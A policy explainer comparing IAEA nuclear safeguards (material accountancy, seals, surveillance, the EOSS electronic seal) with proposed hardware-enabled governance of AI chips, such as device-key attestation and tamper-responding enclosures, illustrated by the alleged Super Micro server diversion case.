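# IAEA seals, surveillance and unattended monitoring compared with hardware-enabled governance of AI chips

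## What nuclear inspectors and chip regulators are trying to detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not turning uranium or plutonium into weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material at a site, then leave, often for months. Before they go, they seal containers and install cameras or radiation sensors where someone might take material out. On the next visit, they use those devices to judge whether the earlier count still holds.

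Researchers and some US legislators want something similar for AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI systems. The US government restricts who may buy the most capable chips, but it has few ways to learn where a chip goes after the sale. Proposals range from chips that report their location to enclosures that erase secret keys when opened. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would put part of this into law.

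In both fields a verifier, such as the IAEA or the US Commerce Department, checks something that a monitored party holds, leaves, and later has to find out whether anything changed. The monitored party may be a state, a company or one person. The verifier worries most about diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a forbidden user, place or purpose.

### A count, and a way to keep it valid

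The IAEA starts with material accountancy, which means counting and measuring nuclear material and comparing the result with declared records. Its equipment manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), grades these methods by the size of loss they can reveal. Counting fuel assemblies or drums can reveal that a whole item is missing. Weighing them, or measuring the neutrons and gamma rays they emit, is accurate to a few per cent and can reveal that part of an item is missing. To detect someone removing small amounts over a long period, inspectors have to send samples to a laboratory, where the measurement error is typically below 1%.

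Reactor operators store used fuel, which contains plutonium, in a deep spent-fuel pond while it cools. An inspector counts the fuel assemblies, compares the count with the operator's records, and can look for the faint blue Cerenkov glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. These checks establish only what was in the pond that day. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists concealment methods that include replacing real fuel with dummy assemblies and borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection. An operator who did the borrowing well could pass every count even if material was missing for most of the year.

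Containment and surveillance (C/S) covers the time between counts. Containment is a physical barrier, such as a cask, a lid or a building wall. Surveillance is observation by an inspector or a recording device. At a pond, the IAEA typically installs two or more cameras that together cover the whole storage area, and sets them to take pictures often enough that an assembly being removed would appear in at least two frames. If the pictures show nobody lifting anything heavy, the earlier count stands and the inspector can skip much of the remeasuring. The IAEA calls this unbroken assurance continuity of knowledge. Surveillance cannot correct the original count, so if the inspector miscounted in March, the error will remain in June even if the footage is good.

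C/S also cannot show by itself that anyone stole anything. Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, writes that these measures give only indications of possible diversion. A camera may lose power, or a forklift may snap a seal. The IAEA resolves such anomalies by verifying the material again, which works in a pond but works badly for thick-walled storage casks that nobody plans to open. Richter argues that C/S matters more for these casks because it is impractical to repeat the count that C/S was supposed to supplement. In such places, the IAEA often uses two independent devices, chosen so that no single trick or fault can defeat both.

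If a location check on a chip fails, an inspector with access can read serial numbers on site. Past use is harder to verify afterward. A chip that spent the last three months on forbidden work has the same weight and serial number as before, so later measurements of the chip are unlikely to fill a gap in the record of its use.

Iran is an example of lost continuity of knowledge. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran has not let them back into the affected sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's board, puts Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. That figure is slightly less precise than it looks because it combines Iran's own declarations and earlier inspections with estimates from past operating records. Satellite images later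 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%, and the IAEA asked to go in and take inventory. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in June that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over all previously declared material at the affected facilities. In November, the agency still could not verify the near-weapons-grade stock, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The agency needs to count the material again before turning the cameras back on can restore continuity of knowledge.

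### How much, and how soon

Designers of a monitoring system have to decide how large a loss it must detect. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current values are 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction.

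Uranium enriched to below 20% has a higher threshold, 75 kg of uranium-235, because it takes more work to turn into a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives an example at the boundary, 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Enriching it further yields 79 to 80 kg of 93.5% material with about the same amount of uranium-235, or three significant quantities of HEU. The text also mentions a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and HEU by a factor of about eight, to around 1 kg and 3 kg. If the proposal is right, the IAEA could fully meet its present goal and still miss enough plutonium for a weapon.

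The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Plutonium or HEU that is already metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds such as plutonium oxide one to three weeks, and plutonium or HEU still inside irradiated fuel one to three months. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. The IAEA uses them to work out a detection time, which is how long it has to notice a step towards a weapon before the last step is complete, and it plans how often to visit accordingly.

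The IAEA's timeliness goal for one significant quantity of HEU is one month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025, when verification was already overdue. The goal has traditionally also been one month for separated plutonium, and three months for plutonium in spent fuel. A fully prepared state that already had the metal could in principle finish its weapon parts in seven to ten days, between two visits that both met the one-month goal. The IAEA treats these goals as performance targets for its own work, and they do not guarantee that it will detect cheating in time.

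The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes the same amount in small portions over time. Chip smugglers could likewise take a truckload at once or one server a month. Unlike nuclear safeguards, however, chip governance has no agreed figure for how many missing chips would matter or how quickly a verifier should notice, so it is hard to judge any claim that a device would detect diversion "in time".

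### AI chips and the reason for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Many AI chips are descended from graphics processors (GPUs), and the best-known seller is the US company Nvidia. A server is a metal case that commonly holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling. A data center is a building that supplies power and cooling to racks of servers, and a large one houses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers train the biggest models on thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas plutonium measurements can be off by a few per cent. But chips are harder to detect when someone carries them through a door, because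 they don't give off radiation that would reveal them.

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times. It says such chips would help China's armed forces, for instance in designing weapons and analysing intelligence. A licence records who is supposed to use the chips and where, but the buyer can still resell them through an intermediary in a third country. US officials sometimes check on sensitive exports in person. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the State Department's Blue Lantern program for arms exports, whose staff check buyers before a licence is granted, before shipment and after delivery. Such visits require staff and the cooperation of people abroad.

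In hardware-enabled governance, the chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) has a built-in function that helps a verifier confirm that a rule is being followed or helps enforce the rule. Wasil and colleagues discuss two such functions, automatic location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses. They would put the reporting function in firmware and drivers, because the chipmaker usually writes both and they are much harder for a user to replace than ordinary programs.

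### One buyer or a whole state

An export-control check concerns a particular buyer. Suppose the Commerce Department has licensed the export of 2,000 chips to a cloud company in Southeast Asia and wants to know whether they are still there. It knows how many it licensed and can get the serial numbers from the manufacturer. If it stops getting answers, it can delay the company's next order while it asks why.

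Nuclear inspectors check whether governments are complying with a treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA monitoring of all their peaceful nuclear activities. *International Nuclear Safeguards*, a US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) guide for reactor vendors, lists three things that the IAEA tries to detect early: diversion from known facilities, undeclared production or processing at those facilities, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. To do this, the agency depends on states to supply information and arrange access. Richter adds that the IAEA can install its own cameras only where the state has agreed, and that it has to work through governments, whereas the European Commission's nuclear inspectors can deal directly with plant operators.

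Both verifiers could use the same device, a chip that shows it is nearby by answering timed signals from a trusted computer. This may be enough for the cloud company, because a reseller would have to defeat the check on every chip shipped, and resale profits would fund only a limited amount of laboratory work. A state could assign a national laboratory to defeat the check. More simply, it could leave every licensed chip in place and do the forbidden training on chips that never had this feature. Wasil and colleagues identify two sources of such chips, domestic manufacture and "legacy hardware" already in circulation before any rule existed.

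Nuclear inspectors can use a wire seal that has to be examined every three months because a treaty lets them into the site. The same seal would do little for a US official who wants to check on chips in a foreign warehouse but has no right to enter it.

### Evidence, difficulty and reaction

Writers on chip security often say "tamper-proof", a word that promises more than locks and enclosures usually deliver. Three narrower terms are more useful.

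- **Tamper-indicating** devices show that someone interfered, without necessarily preventing it. The plastic ring under a bottle cap snaps the first time someone twists the cap.
- **Tamper-resistant** devices make interference difficult or expensive. A thief with an angle grinder will get through a good bicycle lock, but needs time and makes a lot of noise.
- **Tamper-responding** devices do something when someone interferes. The dye pack in a bundle of banknotes bursts and stains the money.

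IAEA seals are tamper-indicating, meaning they are designed to show whether someone has opened them. An operator with wire cutters can remove a simple one in seconds, and the IAEA expects that operators will sometimes have to break a seal in an emergency. A seal works if nobody can put it back without leaving a trace, but an inspector still has to visit and check for that trace.

Perhaps nobody will inspect exported chips in person, in which case the verifier would not learn of a broken seal on a server in a locked room abroad. This is the main reason that chip designers turn to tamper-responding enclosures. In the usual proposal, the chip holds a device key, a secret number it uses to sign messages in a way no other chip can. Opening the enclosure erases the key, so the chip can no longer answer the verifier, who can notice this remotely. A power cut also stops a chip from answering, so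 the verifier would face the same ambiguity that inspectors face when a camera fails. The enclosure must also resist physical attack, because an attacker who gets through it without triggering the erasure leaves the key working, and the verifier wrongly believes the chip is secure.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The table pairs IAEA techniques with proposed chip counterparts that address the same question, though their mechanisms can be very different. "Attestation" means a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity.

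| The verifier's question | IAEA technique | Proposed chip counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| What is there, and how much? | Material accountancy | Inventory of chips by unique identifier |
| Is this the same item? | Seal with a unique identity | Attestation of identity with a device key |
| Has anyone got inside? | Container plus seal | Enclosure that erases the device key when someone opens it |
| Has it moved? | Cameras, and radiation monitors at exits | Location verification, for example by timing a chip's replies; cameras at data center exits |
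| What has the equipment been doing? | Unattended sensors, for example on a reactor's power output | Usage attestation by the chip or by a second processor beside it |

Wasil and colleagues make the most direct link to seals. They review ten ways of checking compliance with a treaty against unauthorized data centers and training runs, and they call IAEA seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. They argue briefly that each seal has its own identifier and reveals tampering, and that inspectors examine it on site. This precedent supports visits to data centers much more than it supports remote reporting by chips, and Wasil and colleagues do not apply it to remote reporting. For location tracking, they cite the IAEA's information systems on nuclear material and the tracing of prescription drugs. For reporting by the chip itself, the closest precedent they find is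 a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That precedent is not encouraging, because in 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the mining limit on one model. Wasil and colleagues describe hardware-dependent methods as promising but long-term, and say their real-world effectiveness is still undetermined.

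In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs and assesses whether an AI version of each is technically, institutionally and politically feasible, and how soon. Krawec sets aside the broad differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states that critics have often cited to dismiss an "IAEA for AI". The paper works through three examples, none of them a seal, a camera or a sensor. Among these, a shared database of public information about AI rates high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, while voluntary reporting by AI developers rates medium.

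Only the remaining example bears on chips. States give the IAEA an itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility, and Krawec's counterpart is a confidential inventory of the hardware in a data center, from chips to cooling systems. Krawec rates it low because no central body has the power to demand such lists. That judgement fits a worldwide treaty better than it fits export control, where the Commerce Department can already make record-keeping a condition of a licence. The department's list would cover only the chips it licensed, and it would still need a way to check that the list was accurate.

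## Seals, and how a chip proves which chip it is

An inventory of casks or chips is useful only if an inspector can match each entry to one object. Nuclear inspectors often do this with seals, small devices that close a loop of wire around a lid or a door. Export officials mostly rely on serial numbers printed on labels. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three people of trying to get around that check by moving labels onto dummy servers.

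*Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, distinguishes tags from seals. A tag identifies an item, and the simplest tag is a serial number or a bar code. A seal records access to the item. IAEA seals do both, because each one has unique markings and opening it leaves damage.

### The container, the wire and the seal

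A sealing system has three parts. A container encloses the material, a wire or optical fiber runs through the closure, and the seal holds its two ends together. The IAEA requires inspectors to examine all three. The seal can be intact even if someone has cut open the back of the container and welded it shut again, or cut the wire and rejoined it a few centimetres from the seal.

Richter writes that the container matters as much as the seal that closes it, and that containers still get too little attention. Much of the difficulty is that inspectors have to check many kinds of container that the IAEA neither designed nor owns. The agency can approve a cabinet design for its own instruments, but the operators of nuclear sites choose the casks, vaults and shipping containers. One IAEA tool scans part of a container's surface with a laser and maps the cracks, pits and dents. Inspectors compare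 the map with an earlier one to see whether this is the same container and whether anyone has cut into it. A server would probably be harder to check this way, because it is a metal box with vents, cables and removable cards, and its owner has ordinary reasons to open it.

An inspector examining a seal must determine whether it is the one the agency attached and whether anyone has opened it since. The ultrasonic sealing bolt, which the IAEA uses on underwater containers of spent fuel, has a separate feature for each check. Randomly arranged metal discs inside the bolt identify it, and another part breaks when someone tries to remove it. The inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the reflections with those on record. If someone has taken the bolt out, the ultrasonic reader detects the break but can still identify the bolt from its discs.

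An original bolt may break for innocent reasons, but an unbroken bolt with the wrong pattern would be much more alarming, because somebody would have had to make and install a substitute.

### A metal cap seal, out and back

The IAEA's most common seal is a copper and brass cap, which the agency adapted in 1966 from a US Internal Revenue Service seal. The agency takes an image of the inside of each cap before the seal is closed, because random scratches and smears of solder there form a pattern that identifies the seal.

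At the site, the inspector passes a multistranded wire around the item to be sealed, brings the ends into the base of the seal and snaps the cap on. The pattern now faces inward, where nobody can see it without opening the seal.

Months or years later, an inspector returns and checks the wire and the container for signs of tampering. The inspector then cuts the wire and takes it and the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Staff there look for signs that someone opened the seal, and compare the scratches inside the cap with the earlier image. If the scratches match, the seal is the one the agency sent out.

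The scratches are useful because they are accidental. A forger with the right press could stamp any number onto a new cap, but would find it much harder to reproduce scratches they had never seen.

The drawback is delay, since the inspector has left the site by the time anyone in Vienna can confirm that the seal was genuine. The inspector also has to destroy the closure for this check. If the scratches do not match, the agency has to go back and ask about a container that may have changed again since. Comparing the scratches is laborious, because staff have traditionally done it by eye for roughly 20,000 of these seals a year.

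### Checking a seal where it hangs

The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a loop of many plastic optical fibers. When the inspector closes it, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks the light in an arbitrary selection of strands. Light shone into the loop then produces a pattern of bright and dark dots unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern immediately after installation and compares it with another photograph taken on the next visit. In the newer version, the photograph also shows reflective metal particles moulded at random into the body of the seal. COBRA seals cost more than metal caps, take longer to install and are sensitive to radiation. This may help to explain why the IAEA was using only about 1,200 a year when Richter described them in 2013, compared with about 18,000 metal caps.

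The IAEA intends eventually to replace the metal cap with the field verifiable passive seal, called "passive" because it has no battery or electronics. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes an aluminium and polycarbonate device that an inspector can attach without tools. Its parts have unique patterns etched into them. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a purpose-built reader, which sends them to headquarters along with the seal's location. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and the reader's software helps compare the photographs. The reader also records who attached the seal, who checked it and when, which staff previously had to track by hand. The IAEA planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023.

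With either design, an inspector who finds a problem is still at the container and can question the operator, look at the camera footage and remeasure the material before anyone has time to rearrange it. But the agency now has to protect the reader and the stored photographs as carefully as the seal, since someone who could swap a reference picture would not need to imitate the seal.

The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* reports that the agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Wagman gives over 17,000 for passive seals alone. The total was about the same in 2009, when the agency removed and checked 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place, or about 28,200 in all. These figures count yearly checks, so they do not show how many seals are on casks and cabinets at any one time. The IAEA also has electronic seals that record each opening, and these are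 more like the enclosures that chip designers propose.

### What happens when experts attack seals

Because so much depends on seals, the IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every system it authorizes. The best-known public results come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia spent years testing seals. In 1997, they and their colleagues reported that they could defeat all 94 designs they had studied, some commercial and some developed by the US government, using quick, cheap and low-tech methods. NTI includes a 2002 analysis by Johnston and Garcia among its key documents on the subject.

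Laboratory attackers can practise on as many seals as they like and fail without consequences. A cheating plant operator has only one seal and has never seen the marks inside it, and a failed attempt will leave the evidence the inspector is looking for. A trained inspector with a reference photograph is also much more likely to notice tampering than a warehouse clerk who only checks that a seal is there. Still, 94 out of 94 is a poor result for the seals, and an intact seal should count as good evidence rather than proof.

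The IAEA also worries that someone could bypass its seals and then repair or counterfeit them, according to DSIAC, a US defense information center. In response, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have made a prototype from a material that "bruises" conspicuously when tampered with. Using two independent devices also helps, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a dual containment and surveillance system for a dry storage site in Brazil among the agency's newly approved approaches.

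### A label, a number and a key

A chip or server normally has a serial number printed on a label, and often a second copy in its electronics that software can read. Both work well for tracking inventory, where nobody is trying to deceive anyone. An auditor can rely on a label to identify the original machine only if the label is hard to move or copy. The electronic copy is a little better because the machine has to be working, but the number isn't secret, and anyone who knows it can write software that reports it.

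A device key avoids this problem because the chip never has to reveal it. At manufacture, the maker gives the chip a pair of very large numbers that are mathematically linked. One is the device key, which stays inside the chip. The other is a public key, which the maker records next to the serial number and can hand to anyone. The check then works as follows:

1. The verifier picks a new random number and sends it to the chip.
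2. The chip uses its device key to compute a signature on that number and sends the signature back.
3. The verifier uses the public key to test the signature. Only the matching device key could have produced a valid one.
4. The verifier looks up the public key in the maker's records to find out which chip it belongs to.

The random number has to be new each time, or a smuggler could record one correct reply and replay it at every later check. Nvidia has built a key of this kind into its data-center chips since the H100 generation, but for a different purpose, which is to let customers confirm that they are sending confidential data to a genuine Nvidia chip.

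Manufacturers can store the key permanently in the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses, or derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random manufacturing variations. A common type of PUF uses ordinary memory cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, mainly because of slight mismatches between transistors designed to be identical. Most cells settle the same way every time, so a few thousand of them give each chip a distinctive, mostly stable pattern. Some cells vary between starts, so the manufacturer also stores a small amount of error-correcting data that lets the chip rebuild exactly the same key. The key is not stored anywhere while the power is off.

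A PUF identifies a chip by irregularities that nobody chose and that a factory would struggle to make twice. The scratches in a metal cap identify a seal in the same way, and an IAEA laser system recognizes cylinders of uranium hexafluoride by the fine structure of their surfaces. The word "unclonable" is somewhat optimistic, because it refers to the difficulty of manufacturing a second chip with the same variations. For some designs that accept many different challenges, researchers have collected enough responses to train software that predicts the rest, which can then impersonate the chip without copying any hardware.

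A valid signature shows that whatever just replied holds the device key. If the key has never left the chip, the reply came from the chip, but an owner with a good laboratory may be able to extract the key. The signature also doesn't show where the chip is or whether anyone has opened the server around it. A metal cap seal, by contrast, is fastened to the item it protects and provides evidence about access, but nobody can read it from another country.

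The IAEA makes and stores its own reference images of its seals, whereas a government checking device keys would normally depend on the chipmaker's list of public keys, even though the chipmaker earns money from the sales under investigation. The government could reduce this dependence by requiring a copy of the list when it grants the licence, before anyone has a reason to alter it.

### The servers in the warehouse

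The case that prosecutors opened in March 2026 concerns servers made by California-based Super Micro Computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, purportedly for its own use. Prosecutors say the defendants arranged these orders for customers in China, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the chips inside.

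Most of this is still only alleged. The three defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. His plea does not prove the case against the other two. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that Chang has not appeared in court and that Super Micro is not a defendant. On 8 December, prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding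 Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that the diversion was partly on behalf of the company Megaspeed and its customers.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had by then staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, at the places where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which the summary of the indictment dates to December 2025. Before that visit, according to prosecutors, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unboxing the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and repacking the machines in the manufacturer's boxes.

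An auditor checking that warehouse against a list of serial numbers could have ticked off every number that the defendants had put on a dummy. Counting boxes would not have helped either, as long as there were enough of them. The stickers were tags that could be moved, so a matching serial number did not prove that the original item was there.

The auditor would have exposed the dummies by checking keys at the machines. A non-working replica cannot sign anything, and a working server with other chips would have lacked the right keys. The auditor would have had to unbox servers and start them up, which is slow in a warehouse without the power and cooling of a data center, but a sample would have been enough. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies and the auditor tests *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every dummy is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If half are dummies, the chance that ten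 tests find none is less than one in a thousand.

Detecting small thefts takes far more testing. If 20 of 2,000 servers are dummies, the auditor would have to test about 280 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The result would have been less reliable if the auditor had sent the challenge over the buyer's network. The real chips were allegedly running, or at least able to run, in China. An accomplice could have forwarded the random number to them and passed back their signatures, which would all have been genuine. To rule this out, the auditor could connect test equipment directly to the server and cut the server off from outside networks. A remote verifier would also need evidence of how far away the chips were, such as the time the reply took.

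Seals could also have revealed the substitution if Super Micro had attached one to each server at the factory and kept reference photographs. The dummies would then have had no seals, or copies whose markings did not match the photographs. Such seals would have been harder to get around than a sticker that comes off with warm air. Even the IAEA's adhesive seals, which it uses for no more than about a day at a time, deform visibly if someone lifts and reattaches them. But honest customers open servers to replace failed parts, so seals on the lids would regularly be broken for innocent reasons. A seal on the shipping carton would be useful only until installation.

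By August, the servers in the $510 million batch had been gone for about three months, so even with perfect equipment, an auditor using any of these checks would have discovered the loss too late to prevent it. Weekly checks starting at delivery could have revealed the loss before later orders shipped.

The indictment also describes people interfering with the audit. According to the summary, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments as the buyer's purchases grew, and Liaw and Chang worked to have those holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped the buyer control what auditors could reach, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and was involved in false leases that made the buyer appear to have room for all its servers. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* also reports an allegation that one company auditor was away from the site during an inspection, enjoying himself at the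 buyer's expense.

Seals and device keys would not have helped much if the person comparing the photographs or choosing which servers to test was working with the smugglers. The IAEA reduces this risk by sending its own staff and keeping its reference images in Vienna. The closest equivalent for chips would be a signed reply sent directly to the Commerce Department, so that the department would not have to trust anyone at the seller or the buyer to report the result. A week after the indictment became public, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill, and Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave that effort new urgency.

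## Enclosures that erase their keys when opened

An electronic seal needs its own secure container, because anyone who gets inside its housing could rewrite its records. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews housings, cabinets and rooms with walls designed to show damage.

The simplest enclosures are passive. The IAEA gives its equipment cabinets a powder-painted finish that is hard to repair without a trace. Anodized aluminium has a thin oxide layer, and a cut exposes the bare metal. Neither needs power, but everyday work in a nuclear plant can scratch them, and an inspector usually has to check them in person. Active enclosures have sensors in or behind the walls, such as optical fibers, conductive fabric or light detectors. They can report a break-in with nobody present, which suits exported chips better, but they tend to cost more and they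 need power.

### The IAEA's electronic seal

The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) is a reusable seal with a small active enclosure. In its 2011 equipment manual, the IAEA describes it as the replacement for an electronic seal from the late 1970s. An inspector runs an optical fiber around a lid or door and connects both ends to a box of electronics.

The box sends a pulse of laser light around the loop about every 125 milliseconds. If the loop is open, the pulse doesn't come back, and the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. An attacker who cut the fiber would have to rejoin it before the next pulse. The light travels in a strand 9 micrometres wide, and the IAEA knows of no way to splice it that fast.

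Opening the loop doesn't damage the seal. The IAEA intended EOSS for places that people have to enter occasionally, so an entry in the log may be innocent. An inspector can compare it with the operator's explanation and any camera footage.

The log is useful only if nobody can edit it, so the box has separate defenses:

1. Microswitches detect someone opening the housing.
2. A foil of very fine wires covers the entire inside of the housing, to detect someone drilling through it.
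3. If either defense detects an intrusion, the seal deletes the secret keys that it uses to authenticate and encrypt its data.
4. An internal emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, keeps enough power in reserve for the deletion.

The emergency battery prevents an attacker from disarming the seal by removing its main batteries, two AA lithium cells that last two years. The main batteries sit in an outer housing, so IAEA staff can replace them without opening the protected part.

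These specifications are 15 years old, and the seals now in use may differ from them. Smartt and Gastelum still cited EOSS as an example in 2015, but they describe optical fibers in its walls, while the manual describes wires. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* includes a plan for sealing and containment instruments, so development continued after the 2011 design.

### Why a missing key is evidence

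Suppose a plant operator opens a sealed cask and then wants to remove the entry from the seal's log. They open the seal's housing, change the record and close the housing without leaving a scratch. The seal deletes its keys when the housing opens, so it can't authenticate its data when the inspector next reads it. The operator can't restore the keys without a copy, and a substitute seal would also fail authentication.

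Smartt and Gastelum write that a tamper-indicating device should leave "non-erasable, unambiguous evidence". A light sensor in a dark box detects light when someone opens the box, but the evidence disappears when they close it unless the sensor has stored a record that nobody can reset. Deleting a key solves this problem because the key stays missing after the intruder has repaired everything else.

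An erased key doesn't prove tampering, because an electronic fault could also destroy it. Nor does it show who opened the housing or whether they touched the nuclear material. The IAEA can read EOSS remotely, which narrows down when the keys were erased. If the seal authenticated its data at noon and failed to at one o'clock, inspectors have an hour of camera footage to examine. If inspectors read the seal only on quarterly visits, they may have three months of footage to examine and may have to measure the material again.

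### The same idea around an AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an enclosure that contains the controlled item itself. In its flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) design, an AI chip and all its memory share a tamper-responding enclosure with a guarantee processor, which checks and reports on the chip's use. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect, encrypt and sign the data passing through.

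If someone breaks in, a detection circuit triggers erasure of all secrets on both processors, including the device key that signs reports. The owner or a regulator could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can set them off remotely.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report, discusses how the enclosure might detect an intruder. A conductor could wind back and forth through the walls while a circuit measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or disturbs it. Another system could fill the enclosure with radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes. The chip would also send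 frequent "all OK" messages, and the verifier would investigate if one failed to arrive.

| | EOSS | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the enclosure | The seal's own electronics | AI chip, memory and guarantee processor |
| Detection | Microswitches and fine-wire foil | Probably a conductive mesh, possibly with radio and other sensors |
| Response | Erases the keys | Erases the keys and, optionally, disables the chip |
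| Backup power | Internal battery lasting about ten years | A battery inside or outside the enclosure |
| Legitimate access | People open the fiber loop and the seal logs it | Preferably none after the enclosure is closed |

FlexHEG's sensors, key erasure and backup battery closely match those in EOSS. Most of what is new comes from putting the controlled item inside the enclosure. Nobody needs to open an EOSS housing to use the uranium in the cask next to it, but FlexHEG has to let an AI chip run at full speed inside a box that nobody may open.

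Disabling the chip is also new. A chip without its device key can't sign reports, but it may still be able to train a model, which might be all that a smuggler wants. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests also erasing a key that the chip needs to start. Petrie and Aarne see a weakness in a related scheme, in which the erased key is the one that decrypts the chip's firmware. An attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

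Physical destruction would avoid that weakness. The enclosure could contain large capacitors that discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits. This would suit existing chips because it doesn't require changing their design. A chip designer could instead build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, which would make the chip unusable. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

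Petrie and Aarne don't think every use requires the chip to be disabled when someone tampers with it. To verify past use, they consider it enough for tampering to leave evidence, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Disabling becomes necessary when the chip's owner has made a promise about future use and might openly break it.

### What banks already use

Banks have long kept their most sensitive keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers in protective enclosures. A bank might use one to check the PINs customers type into cash machines, so that its ordinary computers never handle the keys. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk dates IBM's secure coprocessors for banking to the 1980s. In 1998, IBM began selling the 4758, which had a tamper-responding enclosure and a Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1.

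FIPS 140 is the US government standard for such modules, and Level 4 is its highest level. At Level 3, a module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, it must also detect attempts to get in from any other direction and be protected against abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to make electronics malfunction. Similarly, the EOSS foil detects drilling through the side of a seal's housing, which a microswitch on the lid would miss.

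For more than 25 years, manufacturers have sold enclosures that erase their keys when opened. Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public breaks, but were unsure how well the devices would withstand an attacker with a government's resources.

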